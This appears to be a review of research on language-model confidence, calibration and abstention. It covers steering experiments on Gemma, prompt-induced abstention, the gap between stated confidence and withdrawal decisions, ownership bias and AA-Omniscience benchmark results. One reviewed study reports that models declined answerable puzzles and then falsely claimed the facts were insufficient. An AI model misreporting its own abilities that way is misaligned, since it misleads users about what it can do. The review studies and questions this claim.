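Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions. Averaged over layers 30 to 40, the strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. The pushes were at most about 6% of the size of the activations, far smaller than those Ferrando and colleagues had used. General disruption is unlikely to explain these changes, because opposite pushes had opposite effects.

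When steered most strongly toward low confidence, Gemma answered 33.5% of the questions and got 59.2% of those right, whereas when steered most strongly toward high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. If Gemma kept the answers it gave under low-confidence steering, about half of its additional answers were right. Many of the abstentions that steering removed were therefore on questions that Gemma could answer.

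### Whether the steering changed confidence

The experiment shows that the direction affects abstention, but it is less certain that the direction represents confidence. The margin used to choose the 50 questions includes the probability of abstaining. The low-margin group therefore contained questions on which Gemma had come close to choosing 5, and the direction may partly represent a tendency to choose 5. It probably also partly represents confidence, because the groups differed more in average confidence (64% against 29%) than in the probability of abstaining (12% against 27%). Calculating the direction from Phase 1, which had no fifth option, would have been a cleaner test.

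The same problem affects the mediation analysis, which divides the effect of steering between two possible routes. Steering might move confidence from the abstain option to the real options, or it might change the rule by which a given level of confidence leads to abstention. The researchers attributed 67.1% of the total effect to the shift in confidence and 26.2% to the change of rule, and concluded that steering works mainly through confidence.

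But the researchers measured the shift in confidence as the change in the margin *m*. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstain option had a higher probability than every real one, which is when *m* was below zero. A change in *m* is a change in how close Gemma was to abstaining, so it is close to true by definition that this measure explains most of the change in abstention. They controlled for question difficulty with scores from both GPT-4o and Gemma, but this doesn't remove the overlap between *m* and abstention. The analysis would have been more informative if it had used only the relative confidence among the four real options.

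### Setting the threshold by instruction

In Phase 4, the researchers stated the threshold, *T*, in the prompt. They told the model to silently rate the probability that its answer was right, on a scale from 0 to 100. If the rating was above *T*, the model was to give its answer. Otherwise, it was to output 5, the option to consult an all-knowing model. The researchers repeated the 1,000 questions at thresholds from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points.

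Higher thresholds produced more abstention. For GPT-4o, the threshold and the confidence from Phase 1 affected abstention by similar amounts, and adding confidence to the statistical model raised its pseudo-R² from 0.105 to 0.241.

The models did not follow the instruction exactly. A model that did would be equally likely to answer or abstain when the threshold equals its confidence. The fitted rule for GPT-4o, leaving aside a small adjustment for difficulty, was

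$$T_{50} = 1.80\,c - 97.6$$

with both figures in percent. At 80% confidence this gives 46%, so GPT-4o abstained about half the time at a threshold of 46%, although its confidence was well above that. Below about 54% confidence, the rule has it abstaining more often than not even at a threshold of zero. Part of the mismatch may come from the scale, because the silent rating that the prompt asked for need not equal the corrected token probability.

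The other models combined confidence and threshold differently. At 80% confidence and average difficulty, the even point calculated from their published coefficients is about 62% for Gemma, 70% for Qwen and 96% for DeepSeek. The paper gives lower figures for these three, but its figures leave out the effect of difficulty.

Gemma also needed a different prompt. With the original wording, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and the threshold had no significant effect. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and used one with which Gemma always abstained at a threshold of 100%. Because they chose the prompt for producing abstention, the results show that Gemma's confidence can influence abstention under that prompt, but not that Gemma normally abstains when its confidence is low.

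### What choosing option 5 meant

In Phase 2, option 5 could mean "I don't know which of these is right" or "none of these is right". The warning that some questions had no correct option encouraged the second meaning. A model that wrongly associated the award with someone not on the list might choose 5 without doubting its knowledge. Its confidence in the four listed names would be low in that case too, so the two meanings can't be distinguished from the link between confidence and abstention. The unexplained signal in Gemma's activations, which arose only after the model had processed the options, might be a sign that none of them seemed to fit.

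Other studies have combined the two meanings openly. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) included an option labelled "I Don't Know/ None of the above" and told the model to choose it for either reason. One version of the prompt added that the person asking would be imprisoned and fined if the model made mistakes.

Phase 4 avoids most of this ambiguity because the researchers asked the model about the chance of being right and didn't mention missing answers. Confidence predicted abstention there too, which suggests that the Phase 2 result was not just an effect of the warning. But in Phase 4 the researchers changed the threshold, not the model's confidence. They steered confidence only with the ambiguous prompt from Phase 2, so the best evidence that confidence causes abstention comes from the prompt that makes it hardest to tell what abstaining means.

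Kumaran and colleagues also tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but left it out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of the questions in Phase 2. This is statistically reasonable, since about 40 abstentions are too few for a good fit, but it limits the conclusion. The paper describes confidence-guided abstention as a solution that different models converge on, although it compares only models that abstained often. Llama may have had a very low threshold, or its confidence may not have affected whether it abstained.

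### When the prompt produces the abstention

Ling, Liu and colleagues (July 2025) argued in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that abstention often has little to do with uncertainty. In the current version of the paper, they test DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on puzzles from two logic datasets. Each puzzle gives a set of facts and a conclusion, and the model must reason in writing before labelling the conclusion true or false.

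Given "Unknown" as a third label, the models chose it on 34.5% of puzzles whose answer was true or false, and average accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. GPT-5.4-nano had the largest drop. On one dataset, its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%, and it answered "Unknown" on 69.4% of the puzzles. The position of the label hardly mattered. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed how often the models chose the third label by at most 6.2 points. In one reply, the model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

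The researchers then made the models choose between true and false on the puzzles where they had abstained. The models were right on about 66%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In a separate follow-up, the researchers asked the models whether they had chosen "Unknown" because they could not work out the answer or because the facts did not settle it. The models gave the second reason in 94.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. The researchers concluded that the extra option triggers abstention and that models then deny an ability they have.

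Some of these results have more ordinary explanations. Besides adding an option, the new prompt asked whether the conclusion was "true, false, or undetermined". That wording indicates that some puzzles have no settled answer, and the researchers kept it when they changed the label to "Triangular", so the nonsense word listed after "True" and "False" could only mean "undetermined".

In a logic puzzle, "Unknown" or "Uncertain" can also be an answer, meaning that the facts don't settle the matter. One puzzle implied that a man called Jack was human and therefore not a phone. GPT-5.4-nano missed this, reasoned that nothing in the facts made Jack an iPhone, and replied "Uncertain" when the right label was "False". The researchers treat this as the model withholding a right answer it had reached. It looks more like a mistake in logic, since "Uncertain" here means "this doesn't follow". A model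 that has made such a mistake will naturally describe the facts as insufficient.

The 66% also needs careful interpretation, because before the second attempt the researchers told the model to pay more attention and overcome its limits, and that it could reason the question out. If a model either knows an answer or guesses between two, the share it knows is 2 × 0.66 − 1, or about 32%. The researchers therefore estimate that the models could solve at least about a third of the puzzles they had declined. The rest may have been beyond them. These results may not hold for the public versions of the models, because the researchers used versions that a partner company runs on its own computers, and they report that those performed very differently.

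The effect was much smaller on questions closer to factual recall. When Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions on school science, medicine and general academic subjects, the models chose it at most 2.5% of the time. Models abstained on 27% to 82% of the SimpleQA questions, but those questions were harder for the models tested and the prompt explicitly encouraged abstention. For factual questions, the prompt's instructions on when to abstain may matter more than the option itself.

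### How confidence and the prompt can both matter

The findings are compatible if the prompt affects how readily a model abstains and confidence affects which questions it abstains on. In the logistic model, a prompt that encourages abstention would raise $\beta_0$ and leave the effect of confidence in place. With the fitted values, Gemma abstains on 23% of questions at 60% confidence and on 5% at 90%. If a more cautious prompt raised $\beta_0$ by 2, those rates would become 69% and 29%. Gemma's knowledge would be unchanged, and it would still abstain more on questions where its confidence was low.

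The logic puzzle results fit this account fairly well. The models chose "Unknown" on 85.1% of the puzzles where it was the right label and on 34.5% of those where it was wrong, so they were not choosing it at random. They also chose it more often on puzzles that needed more steps. When made to choose an answer to the puzzles they had declined, they were right 66% of the time, compared with about 79% on all the puzzles before "Unknown" was an option.

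Training also affects how readily a model abstains. In Olmo-3-7B, a small open model, adding the option to abstain raised the probability of "Unknown" most in the last layers. The rise was largest in a version trained to follow instructions and smaller in the base model, and there was almost no rise in a version trained from the base model by reinforcement learning. This is consistent with the evidence that chat training makes models decline to answer when features that respond to unfamiliar names are active. In the Gemma 4 family, instruction tuning increased abstention in the smaller models but made little difference in the larger ones.

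An abstention rate is therefore a poor measure of how much a model knows unless the prompt stays the same. But the threshold model may be too simple, because adding the option to abstain can also change a language model's confidence. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma preferred the same real option in both phases on 77.5% of the questions it answered in Phase 2 and on 66.9% of those it declined.

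### Confidence that a model does not use

A model could report useful confidence but not use it when deciding whether to answer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tests this by telling models how many points they will lose for a wrong answer, from 0 to 100, and letting them abstain. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns none, a penalty of 100 makes answering worthwhile only above 99% confidence. A model that used its confidence should therefore decline nearly everything on a very hard test. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, abstention barely changed as the penalty rose. At high penalties, the models lost far more points than they would have if outside software had used their stated confidence to decide when to abstain.

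This seems to conflict with Phase 4, where the models did respond to a stated threshold. But the Phase 4 prompt gave both the threshold and the rule for applying it, whereas here the model had to work out from the penalty how confident it needed to be. Models may be able to follow a rule about confidence even if they can't work it out themselves.

*LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (May 2026) asked nine models for their confidence before and after each of 100 problems involving text, code and images. In most models, accuracy rose with confidence, but low confidence did not consistently lead to longer written reasoning. Claude models often wrote shorter reasoning when their confidence was high, while several open models wrote longer reasoning. The title is therefore too strong for the Claude models, which may have made some use of their confidence. Length is also a rough measure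 of effort, because some problems need longer solutions.

The researchers then built software that used Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence to decide when to try again. After each attempt, a small classifier used the model's confidence before and after answering to either accept the answer or ask for another, up to four attempts. If Claude had made more than one attempt, it was given a separate prompt to choose the best answer. On 1,859 problems in science, programming and visual reasoning, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts. Making four attempts at every problem and having a model choose among them reached 53.7% at nearly twice the cost.

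This shows that stated confidence can help decide where to direct effort, but it is less clear how much of the gain came from confidence. In a smaller test on 100 problems, the full system scored 47.0% (give or take about 10 points), compared with 45.7% when the software retried randomly chosen problems with the same average number of attempts. In the main results, the gains were concentrated on problems where Claude gave its first answer with low confidence. Accuracy on high-confidence problems fell slightly, from 67% to 64%.

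The paper has little direct bearing on recall of facts, because its problems mostly call for reasoning and the models could not abstain or search. Retrying makes sense when another method might solve the problem, but a model that doesn't know a birth year can't work it out by trying again. Gekhman and colleagues found that repeated attempts often fail even where the fact may be stored.

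## What confidence stated after an answer measures

In the four-phase study, Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, but still helped predict when a model would abstain. Stated confidence may therefore have more to do with what a model is about to do than with whether its answer is right. In June 2026, Kumaran tested this by having models answer a question, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to keep or withdraw the answer.

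### Rating an answer, then keeping or withdrawing it

The main tests used Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, all answering without written reasoning. The questions came from the four-option version of SimpleQA and the science and engineering parts of MMLU-Pro, which have ten options.

After a model answered a question, Kumaran showed it the question and answer in a separate prompt and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The model chose one of the same ten phrases as in the four-phase study. In another prompt, Kumaran asked for a whole number from 0 to 100. Kumaran did not mention in either prompt that the model might later withdraw the answer. In a final prompt, Kumaran showed the model the question and answer again and asked whether to give the answer to the user or abstain, in which case the user would get "I don't know".

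In the four-phase study, the option to abstain appeared next to the possible answers and could change which one the model preferred. Here the answer was already fixed, so the grade, the confidence rating and the later decision all referred to the same answer.

### The decision-truth gap

Kumaran measured how well each kind of confidence predicted the decision and how well it predicted correctness, then subtracted:

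$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{withdrawal}} - \mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

The first term measures how well confidence ranks the answers the model keeps above those it withdraws. A positive gap means that confidence is a better predictor of whether the model keeps an answer than of whether the answer is correct. The table gives the results for SimpleQA, with confidence stated in the ten phrases. Each pair of AUROCs lists correctness first and withdrawal second, with the gap in brackets.

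| Model | Withdrew, of its right answers | Withdrew, of its wrong answers | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 62% | 75% | 0.56, 0.79 (+0.23) | 0.62, 0.77 (+0.14) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 14% | 17% | 0.53, 0.80 (+0.26) | 0.66, 0.62 (−0.04) |
| GPT-4o | 65% | 85% | 0.59, 0.71 (+0.12) | 0.74, 0.84 (+0.10) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 7% | 13% | 0.56, 0.65 (+0.10) | 0.73, 0.67 (−0.06) |

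Across both sets of questions, token probabilities separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the phrases. The gap ranged from +0.05 to +0.26 for the phrases and from −0.06 to +0.14 for token probabilities. The 0-to-100 ratings mostly gave results similar to those for the phrases, although Gemma 4 rated nearly every MMLU-Pro answer 100.

The contrast is weaker on factual questions than the overall result suggests. The two large gaps for token probabilities, in Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, are both on SimpleQA. GPT-4o's confidence phrases were more closely related to its withdrawals than to whether its answers were correct, but its token probabilities predicted both better than the phrases did.

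The withdrawal prompt warned that some questions had no correct option, the same warning that made abstention hard to interpret in the four-phase study. Kumaran repeated the test without it. GPT-4o then withdrew 35% of its SimpleQA answers instead of 72%, but the gap for the phrases remained positive for every model on both sets of questions, so the warning can't explain the gap.

However, a positive gap doesn't show that anything is wrong with a model's confidence. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on half its answers and a 40% chance on the rest, states those probabilities as its confidence, and withdraws every answer below 60%. Its confidence predicts withdrawal perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.71, because some of the 80% answers are wrong and some of the 40% answers are right. The gap is 0.29, larger than any in the table, even though the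 model is perfectly calibrated.

### Two accounts of the gap

Kumaran recognises this problem and sets out two accounts. In one, stated confidence *V* is an estimate of how likely the answer is to be true, *T*, plus some random error *N*. In the other, *V* contains an added component *D*, which reflects the model's readiness to commit and is unrelated to correctness. In both accounts, the model withdraws the answer when *V* falls below a threshold τ:

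$$V = T + N \quad\text{or}\quad V = T + D, \qquad \text{withdraw when } V < \tau$$

To tell them apart, Kumaran tried to remove *T* and examine what was left. Because *T* can't be observed, Kumaran used token-probability confidence in its place, as the best available guide to correctness. For each model and set of questions, Kumaran fitted a straight line that predicted stated confidence from token probability. The residual is the difference between the stated confidence and the line's prediction.

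Kumaran argues that if stated confidence is just a noisy estimate of truth, the residual is noise and should predict neither correctness nor withdrawal. If stated confidence contains readiness to commit, the residual should predict withdrawal but not correctness. The results for the phrases fitted the second pattern, with the residual's median AUROC at 0.64 for withdrawal and 0.49 for correctness.

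The argument is flawed because a noisy estimate would produce this pattern too. The two formulas differ only in the name of the second term. The model withdraws an answer when *V*, including its error, is below the threshold, so a large negative error can cause a withdrawal on its own. If *T* and *N* are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, and the model withdraws half its answers, then *N* alone predicts withdrawal with an AUROC of 0.83 but predicts correctness only at chance (0.5).

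Kumaran's prediction would hold if the error affected only the rating and the model based its decision on *T* alone, but the results count against that. Stated confidence and the later decision evidently share something that token probabilities don't capture, but it could be a shared mistake. A model that wrongly treats an answer as correct will rate it highly and then keep it. The prompts for the rating and the later decision were also much alike. Both included the question and the model's previous answer and required a judgement on that answer, while the token probabilities came from the prompt in which the model chose the answer.

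Kumaran puts particular weight on cases where the residual's AUROC for correctness fell below 0.5, meaning that lower residuals went with right answers. The subtraction itself can produce this pattern, so it isn't necessarily evidence against a noisy estimate. Gemma 4 rated nearly every MMLU-Pro answer at 100, and subtracting a multiple of token probability from a nearly constant rating leaves a residual that ranks answers in roughly the reverse order of token probability. The residual's AUROC for correctness was 0.215, close to the 0.20 that would result from reversing token probability, which had an AUROC of 0.80. Ratings clustered less tightly at the top of the scale would have a similar but weaker effect. This effect wouldn't explain why the residual predicted withdrawal, though, because a reversed confidence score should predict that badly too.

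The size of the effect also varied widely. For Gemma 4 on SimpleQA, the phrases kept about 90% of their above-chance ability to predict withdrawal after Kumaran removed their overlap with token probability. For GPT-4o, they kept 17%, as the AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.54.

The reverse analysis is easier to interpret. Kumaran removed whatever token probability shared with the phrases, and the remainder still separated right from wrong answers with a median AUROC of 0.69. Token probabilities therefore contain information about correctness that is missing from these models' stated confidence.

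### Models that reason before answering

Kumaran also tested Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 235B with written reasoning. The models answered questions from SimpleQA and MMLU-Pro, difficult graduate-level questions from SuperGPQA, and free-form questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, with a median of +0.16. On SimpleQA it ranged from +0.04 for Gemini to +0.16 for Qwen.

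Both the rating prompt and the withdrawal prompt included the model's written reasoning. If the model admitted in that reasoning that it was guessing, the admission could both lower the rating and encourage withdrawal, without a hidden readiness to commit causing either. Comparing the ratings with token probabilities also helps less here, because by the end of a long chain of reasoning a model usually gives almost all the probability to one option. In four of the seven cases where both measures were available, stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did.

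Good calibration on an easy test can be misleading. Gemini got 91% of questions right on SimpleQA, and its stated confidence had an ECE of only 0.02. On Humanity's Last Exam, it got 32% right and its ECE was 0.48. Its ratings most likely stayed high on both tests, and matched its accuracy on SimpleQA only because that accuracy was also high.

### The state just after the answer

Other evidence comes from *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026), which traced where in its activations Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence rating. The prompt requested the rating after the answer, so activations at the line break directly following the answer couldn't depend on the request. Yet steering the activations there raised or lowered the rating, while steering one token later had no effect.

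They then took the activations at the line break from a question where Gemma had reported low confidence and put them into one where it had reported high confidence. Its reported confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had much less effect, so general disruption doesn't explain the drop. Gemma seems to evaluate an answer as it finishes writing it, then use the stored result if asked how confident it is.

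These stored activations explained much of the variation in stated confidence that token probabilities left unexplained. The researchers took this as a sign of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. Kumaran's June results complicate that reading, because the part of stated confidence that token probabilities didn't explain did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The evaluation may therefore use more information without being more accurate.

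For the June study, Kumaran trained two probes on Gemma 4's activations at the token after the answer, which came before the withdrawal prompt. One predicted whether the answer was right, with an AUROC of 0.66, and the other predicted whether the model would later withdraw the answer, with an AUROC of 0.94. In Gemma 3 the figures were 0.64 and 0.95. The two probes' directions in Gemma 4 were almost exactly at right angles, which Kumaran takes as a sign that the model represents commitment and correctness separately.

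Some difference between the probes is to be expected, even for a model that withdrew answers purely on its best estimate of truth. Its decisions would still be easier to predict than correctness, because the same network computes the decision from the same question and answer, with no random sampling. Correctness depends on the world, and if the model never learned a fact, its activations can't show whether the answer is right.

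It is also unclear when the signal emerges. For comparison, Kumaran trained probes at the end of the question, before the list of options. These probes had an AUROC of only 0.68 for withdrawal, and Kumaran concluded that the signal emerges largely after the model has answered. But the four-phase study had found that Gemma's confidence signal arose as it processed the options, so much of the increase in AUROC could have come from reading them.

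Kumaran also tested whether the activations behind stated confidence affect the decision to withdraw an answer. The experiment steered Gemma 4 along the difference in activations between answers it rated high and low, after removing any overlap with the equivalent direction for token probability. Pushing towards low confidence made the model withdraw more answers. Pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because Gemma 4 withdrew few answers to begin with. This is the best evidence that stated confidence and withdrawal have a common cause beyond token probability. That cause could still be either readiness to commit or a mistaken belief that the answer is right, since either would affect both stated confidence and withdrawal.

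The inference therefore holds only in part. Stated confidence predicts a model's later decision better than it predicts correctness, and this result holds across changes of prompt, rating scale and model. But Kumaran has not shown that stated confidence reflects anything unrelated to the model's estimate of truth. A more direct test would change the model's willingness to commit without changing the evidence, for example by telling it before the rating that a mistake would have very serious consequences. If stated confidence is purely an estimate of correctness, this warning should not change it.

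### Instruction tuning and the chat format

The gap concerns how confidence ranks answers, while *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, also from June 2026, is about how high that confidence is. The researchers tested six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, each in base and instruction-tuned versions, to find out whether chat models are badly calibrated because of their training or because of the chat format, the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's.

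Earlier comparisons had usually changed the instruction tuning and the markers together, so the researchers also ran the instruction-tuned models on plain text without the markers. On MMLU, they compared the probability each model gave to each option letter with whether that option was right.

| Version | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 68.1% | 0.06 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain text | 71.8% | 0.19 |
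| Instruction-tuned, chat format | 72.9% | 0.22 |

Instruction tuning accounts for most of the loss of calibration, and the chat format adds a little more. The effect was largest in the smallest Gemma model, where ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.38 with tuning and to 0.42 with the chat format. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training on human preferences also worsened the calibration of GPT-4's answer probabilities, possibly because the reward models used in this training, which predict how much people will like a reply, tend to favour confident replies.

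### The same answer from the model or the user

The researchers next asked the models directly about their confidence, in three ways: P(True), a percentage, and a choice of seven phrases from "Very low" to "Very high". They placed an answer either in the assistant's message, as if the model had given it, or in the user's message along with the question. With all three methods, every model gave higher average confidence to answers in the assistant's message. The average difference was 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 27 for phrases.

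The difference varied widely between the models included in the averages. When models stated their confidence as percentages, it was 35 points for the larger Qwen model and less than 2 for the larger Llama. In a separate test on GPT-5.2, it was 8 points for P(True), 11 for percentages and 22 for phrases.

The result is also contrary to what flattery would produce. Chat models often agree with their users, so one might have expected them to give more credit to the user's answer.

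But the researchers placed each of the four options in the assistant's message in turn, so three out of four answers attributed to the model were wrong. If a model is right 73% of the time, the fact that it gave an answer is some reason to trust that answer, but this model would not have chosen most of the answers attributed to it. The wording also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", so the position of the answer was not the only difference.

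Some other tests avoid part of this problem. On a version of MMLU without answer options, the models judged a single answer to each question, and the average difference was still 8 to 20 points, depending on the method. Similar differences appeared on school maths problems and TruthfulQA.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) ran a stronger control in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, using answers that the model had actually chosen. They asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was right for a city, then asked again in a second prompt that either showed the model's original answer or replaced it with "xx". Some versions of the second prompt also included advice from another, fictitious model. They measured confidence with corrected token probabilities, not stated ratings.

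Seeing its own answer raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also reduced how often the model changed its answer, from 32.5% to 13.1% across all versions of the prompt. When the model received no advice, its confidence was almost perfectly calibrated with the answer hidden but 21 points too high with the answer shown. Showing the answer added no new evidence, since the model's original confidence already reflected its reasons for choosing that answer.

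The researchers then told the model that the displayed answer came from a different model of similar size. The model no longer tended to stick with that answer, changing 33.2% of answers when the original was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Because this test changed the stated source but not the answer, it is better evidence than the MMLU test that ownership matters.

Simple copying doesn't explain the effect either. On an easy task about even numbers, when the researchers showed the model a wrong answer as its own, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real, correct answers. The model also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted a hidden answer. Its confidence moved about 2.6 times as far as the advice's stated reliability justified.

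### Presenting the model's answer as the user's

As a remedy, the MMLU study suggests copying the model's answer into a new user message and asking how likely it is to be correct. This needs no retraining and works through an ordinary chat interface. The table gives the average ECE across the six models.

| Version | P(True) | Percentage | Phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
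| Instruction-tuned, chat format, shown as the model's answer | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format, shown as the user's answer | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.24 |

The remedy recovers about half of the calibration lost on P(True) and most of the calibration lost on percentages. On phrases, the tuned models end up better calibrated than the base models.

These ECE figures would be a misleading guide to ordinary use. The models rated all four options separately, and only one was right, so a calibrated model's ratings should add up to 100% for each question. Depending on the method, the totals averaged 198% to 315% when the options appeared as the model's own answers, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as the user's. Almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration on this test. In normal use, a model rates only the answer it chose, which is much more likely to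 be right. If the model is right 75% of the time and states 80% confidence, subtracting 18 points would leave it underconfident.

The MMLU study doesn't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether changing the speaker also helps to pick out wrong answers. The study found little separation between the confidence scores for right and wrong answers under either presentation. Relabelling the scale with a set of graded answers would also correct the level of confidence. Changing the speaker needs no graded answers, but users should check it on some before relying on it.

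### Better ranking at an inflated level

These results are compatible with Kale's finding that confidence is a slightly better guide after an answer than before it. Kale compared a model's rating of its answer with its earlier forecast, while the tests of ownership compared two ratings of the same answer. A forecast can also be inflated, so a later rating can be more accurate than the forecast and still be too high.

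Suppose a model gets 60% of its answers right and gives the following average confidence:

| Judgement | Right answers | Wrong answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before answering | 85% | 80% | 83% |
| Afterwards, as its own answer | 84% | 72% | 79% |
| Afterwards, as the user's answer | 66% | 54% | 61% |

The difference in the model's confidence between right and wrong answers grows from 5 points before answering to 12 points after. Kale found a similarly small gain in discrimination on factual questions. Average confidence after answering is still 19 points above accuracy. When the answer is presented as the user's, nearly all of that excess disappears, but the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers stays at 12 points.

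The level falls after the answer in this example, but it rose in the smaller of the two models that Finlay and colleagues trained.

Kumaran's result is also compatible with this small gain. Stated confidence can predict correctness better after the model has answered than before, and still be much better at predicting whether the model will keep its answer than whether that answer is correct. Correcting for ownership by lowering every rating by the same amount wouldn't change either AUROC, so the decision-truth gap would stay the same. Someone who can check only the ten least certain of a hundred answers would still check the same ten.

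## How the strongest models of 2026 answer and abstain

Most of the models in these experiments are small or several generations old. For the newest models, the best public record comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of hard factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has run it on dozens of models since November 2025. The test measures how often a model answers correctly, answers incorrectly or abstains, but it doesn't collect confidence ratings.

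### The questions and the prompt

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original test, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from academic and industry sources and removed ambiguous ones. The researchers also tried the questions on models from several companies to make sure they were hard enough. The questions include which county contained the farm in dispute in a named 1963 Arkansas court case, and what the heating value of coal coke is to one decimal place.

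The models answer without documents or search. The prompt tells them to give only the answer, and to say so if they don't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second language model then grades each reply as right, partly right, wrong or not attempted. For the coke question, "24.8" is right, "25" is partly right and "28.0" is wrong. A reply that admits ignorance counts as not attempted, even if it then names the right person as one of two possibilities.

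The grading is strict in places. One example given to the grading model marks "1.5" wrong when the right answer is software version "1.5.0". Some of the errors are therefore incomplete answers rather than inventions. The prompt encourages models to abstain but doesn't state the penalty for a mistake. Since wording can change how often a model abstains, the results apply only to this prompt.

### The net score and the hallucination rate

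Let *c* be the number of right answers, *p* partly right, *i* wrong and *a* not attempted. The test's two main measures are

$$\text{Net score} = 100 \cdot \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}, \qquad \text{Hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

The net score is the percentage of questions the model gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong. It ranges from −100 to 100, and abstaining does not change it. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it abstained on.

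In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. These figures imply that it answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't answer correctly, was therefore about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%.

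About 13% of Fable's answers are wrong if we leave out the partly right ones (12 out of 91), so the 57% figure does not mean that Fable makes up more than half of its answers. The questions are also unusually hard, so its error rate on everyday questions should be lower.

### Progress since November 2025

When the test came out, the best net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth. The two most accurate models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, each got 39% right, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a much smaller model, got only 16% right, but its hallucination rate was 26%. Its net score works out at about −6, better than GPT-5's −10.

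Scores then rose quickly. The table shows models' results on the original version of the test, as percentages of all questions except in the last two columns. These values are calculated from the published figures: the shares of wrong and declined answers, the net scores for GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and the hallucination rates for Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
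|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 4.8 | 48% |
| GPT-5 | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 40 | 7 | 13 | about 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 23 | 33 | about 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 38 | 3 | 21 | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63 | 19 | 18 | 43 | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50 | 8 | 42 | 42 | 15% |

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives the figures for the two newest models, and its *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives those for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 3 Pro's score comes from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's comes from an early copy of Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience*.

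In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, dropped the 600 it had published, corrected some others and added new ones, for a total of 3,000. Most models score lower on the new version. Fable's 67 is therefore not directly comparable with the 4.8 from a year earlier, but easier questions can't explain the rise.

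### Knowing more and declining more

A model can raise its net score by getting more questions right or by declining questions it would have got wrong. Google's models improved mainly by declining. Gemini 4 Argon got 50% of questions right, slightly fewer than the 53% Gemini 3 Pro got ten months earlier, but wrong answers fell from 40% to about 8%, which alone more than tripled the net score.

OpenAI's improvement in September also came mostly from declining or giving partial answers instead of wrong ones. From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, right answers rose by 4 percentage points and wrong answers fell by about 19, so at most 4 of those 19 points can have come from turning wrong answers into right ones.

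GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had almost the same net score because Astra's share of correct answers was 13 points higher but Argon gave far fewer wrong answers. ChatGPT and GPT-4 differed in a similar way in 2023, when they had about the same amount of knowledge but declined to answer very different shares of the questions.

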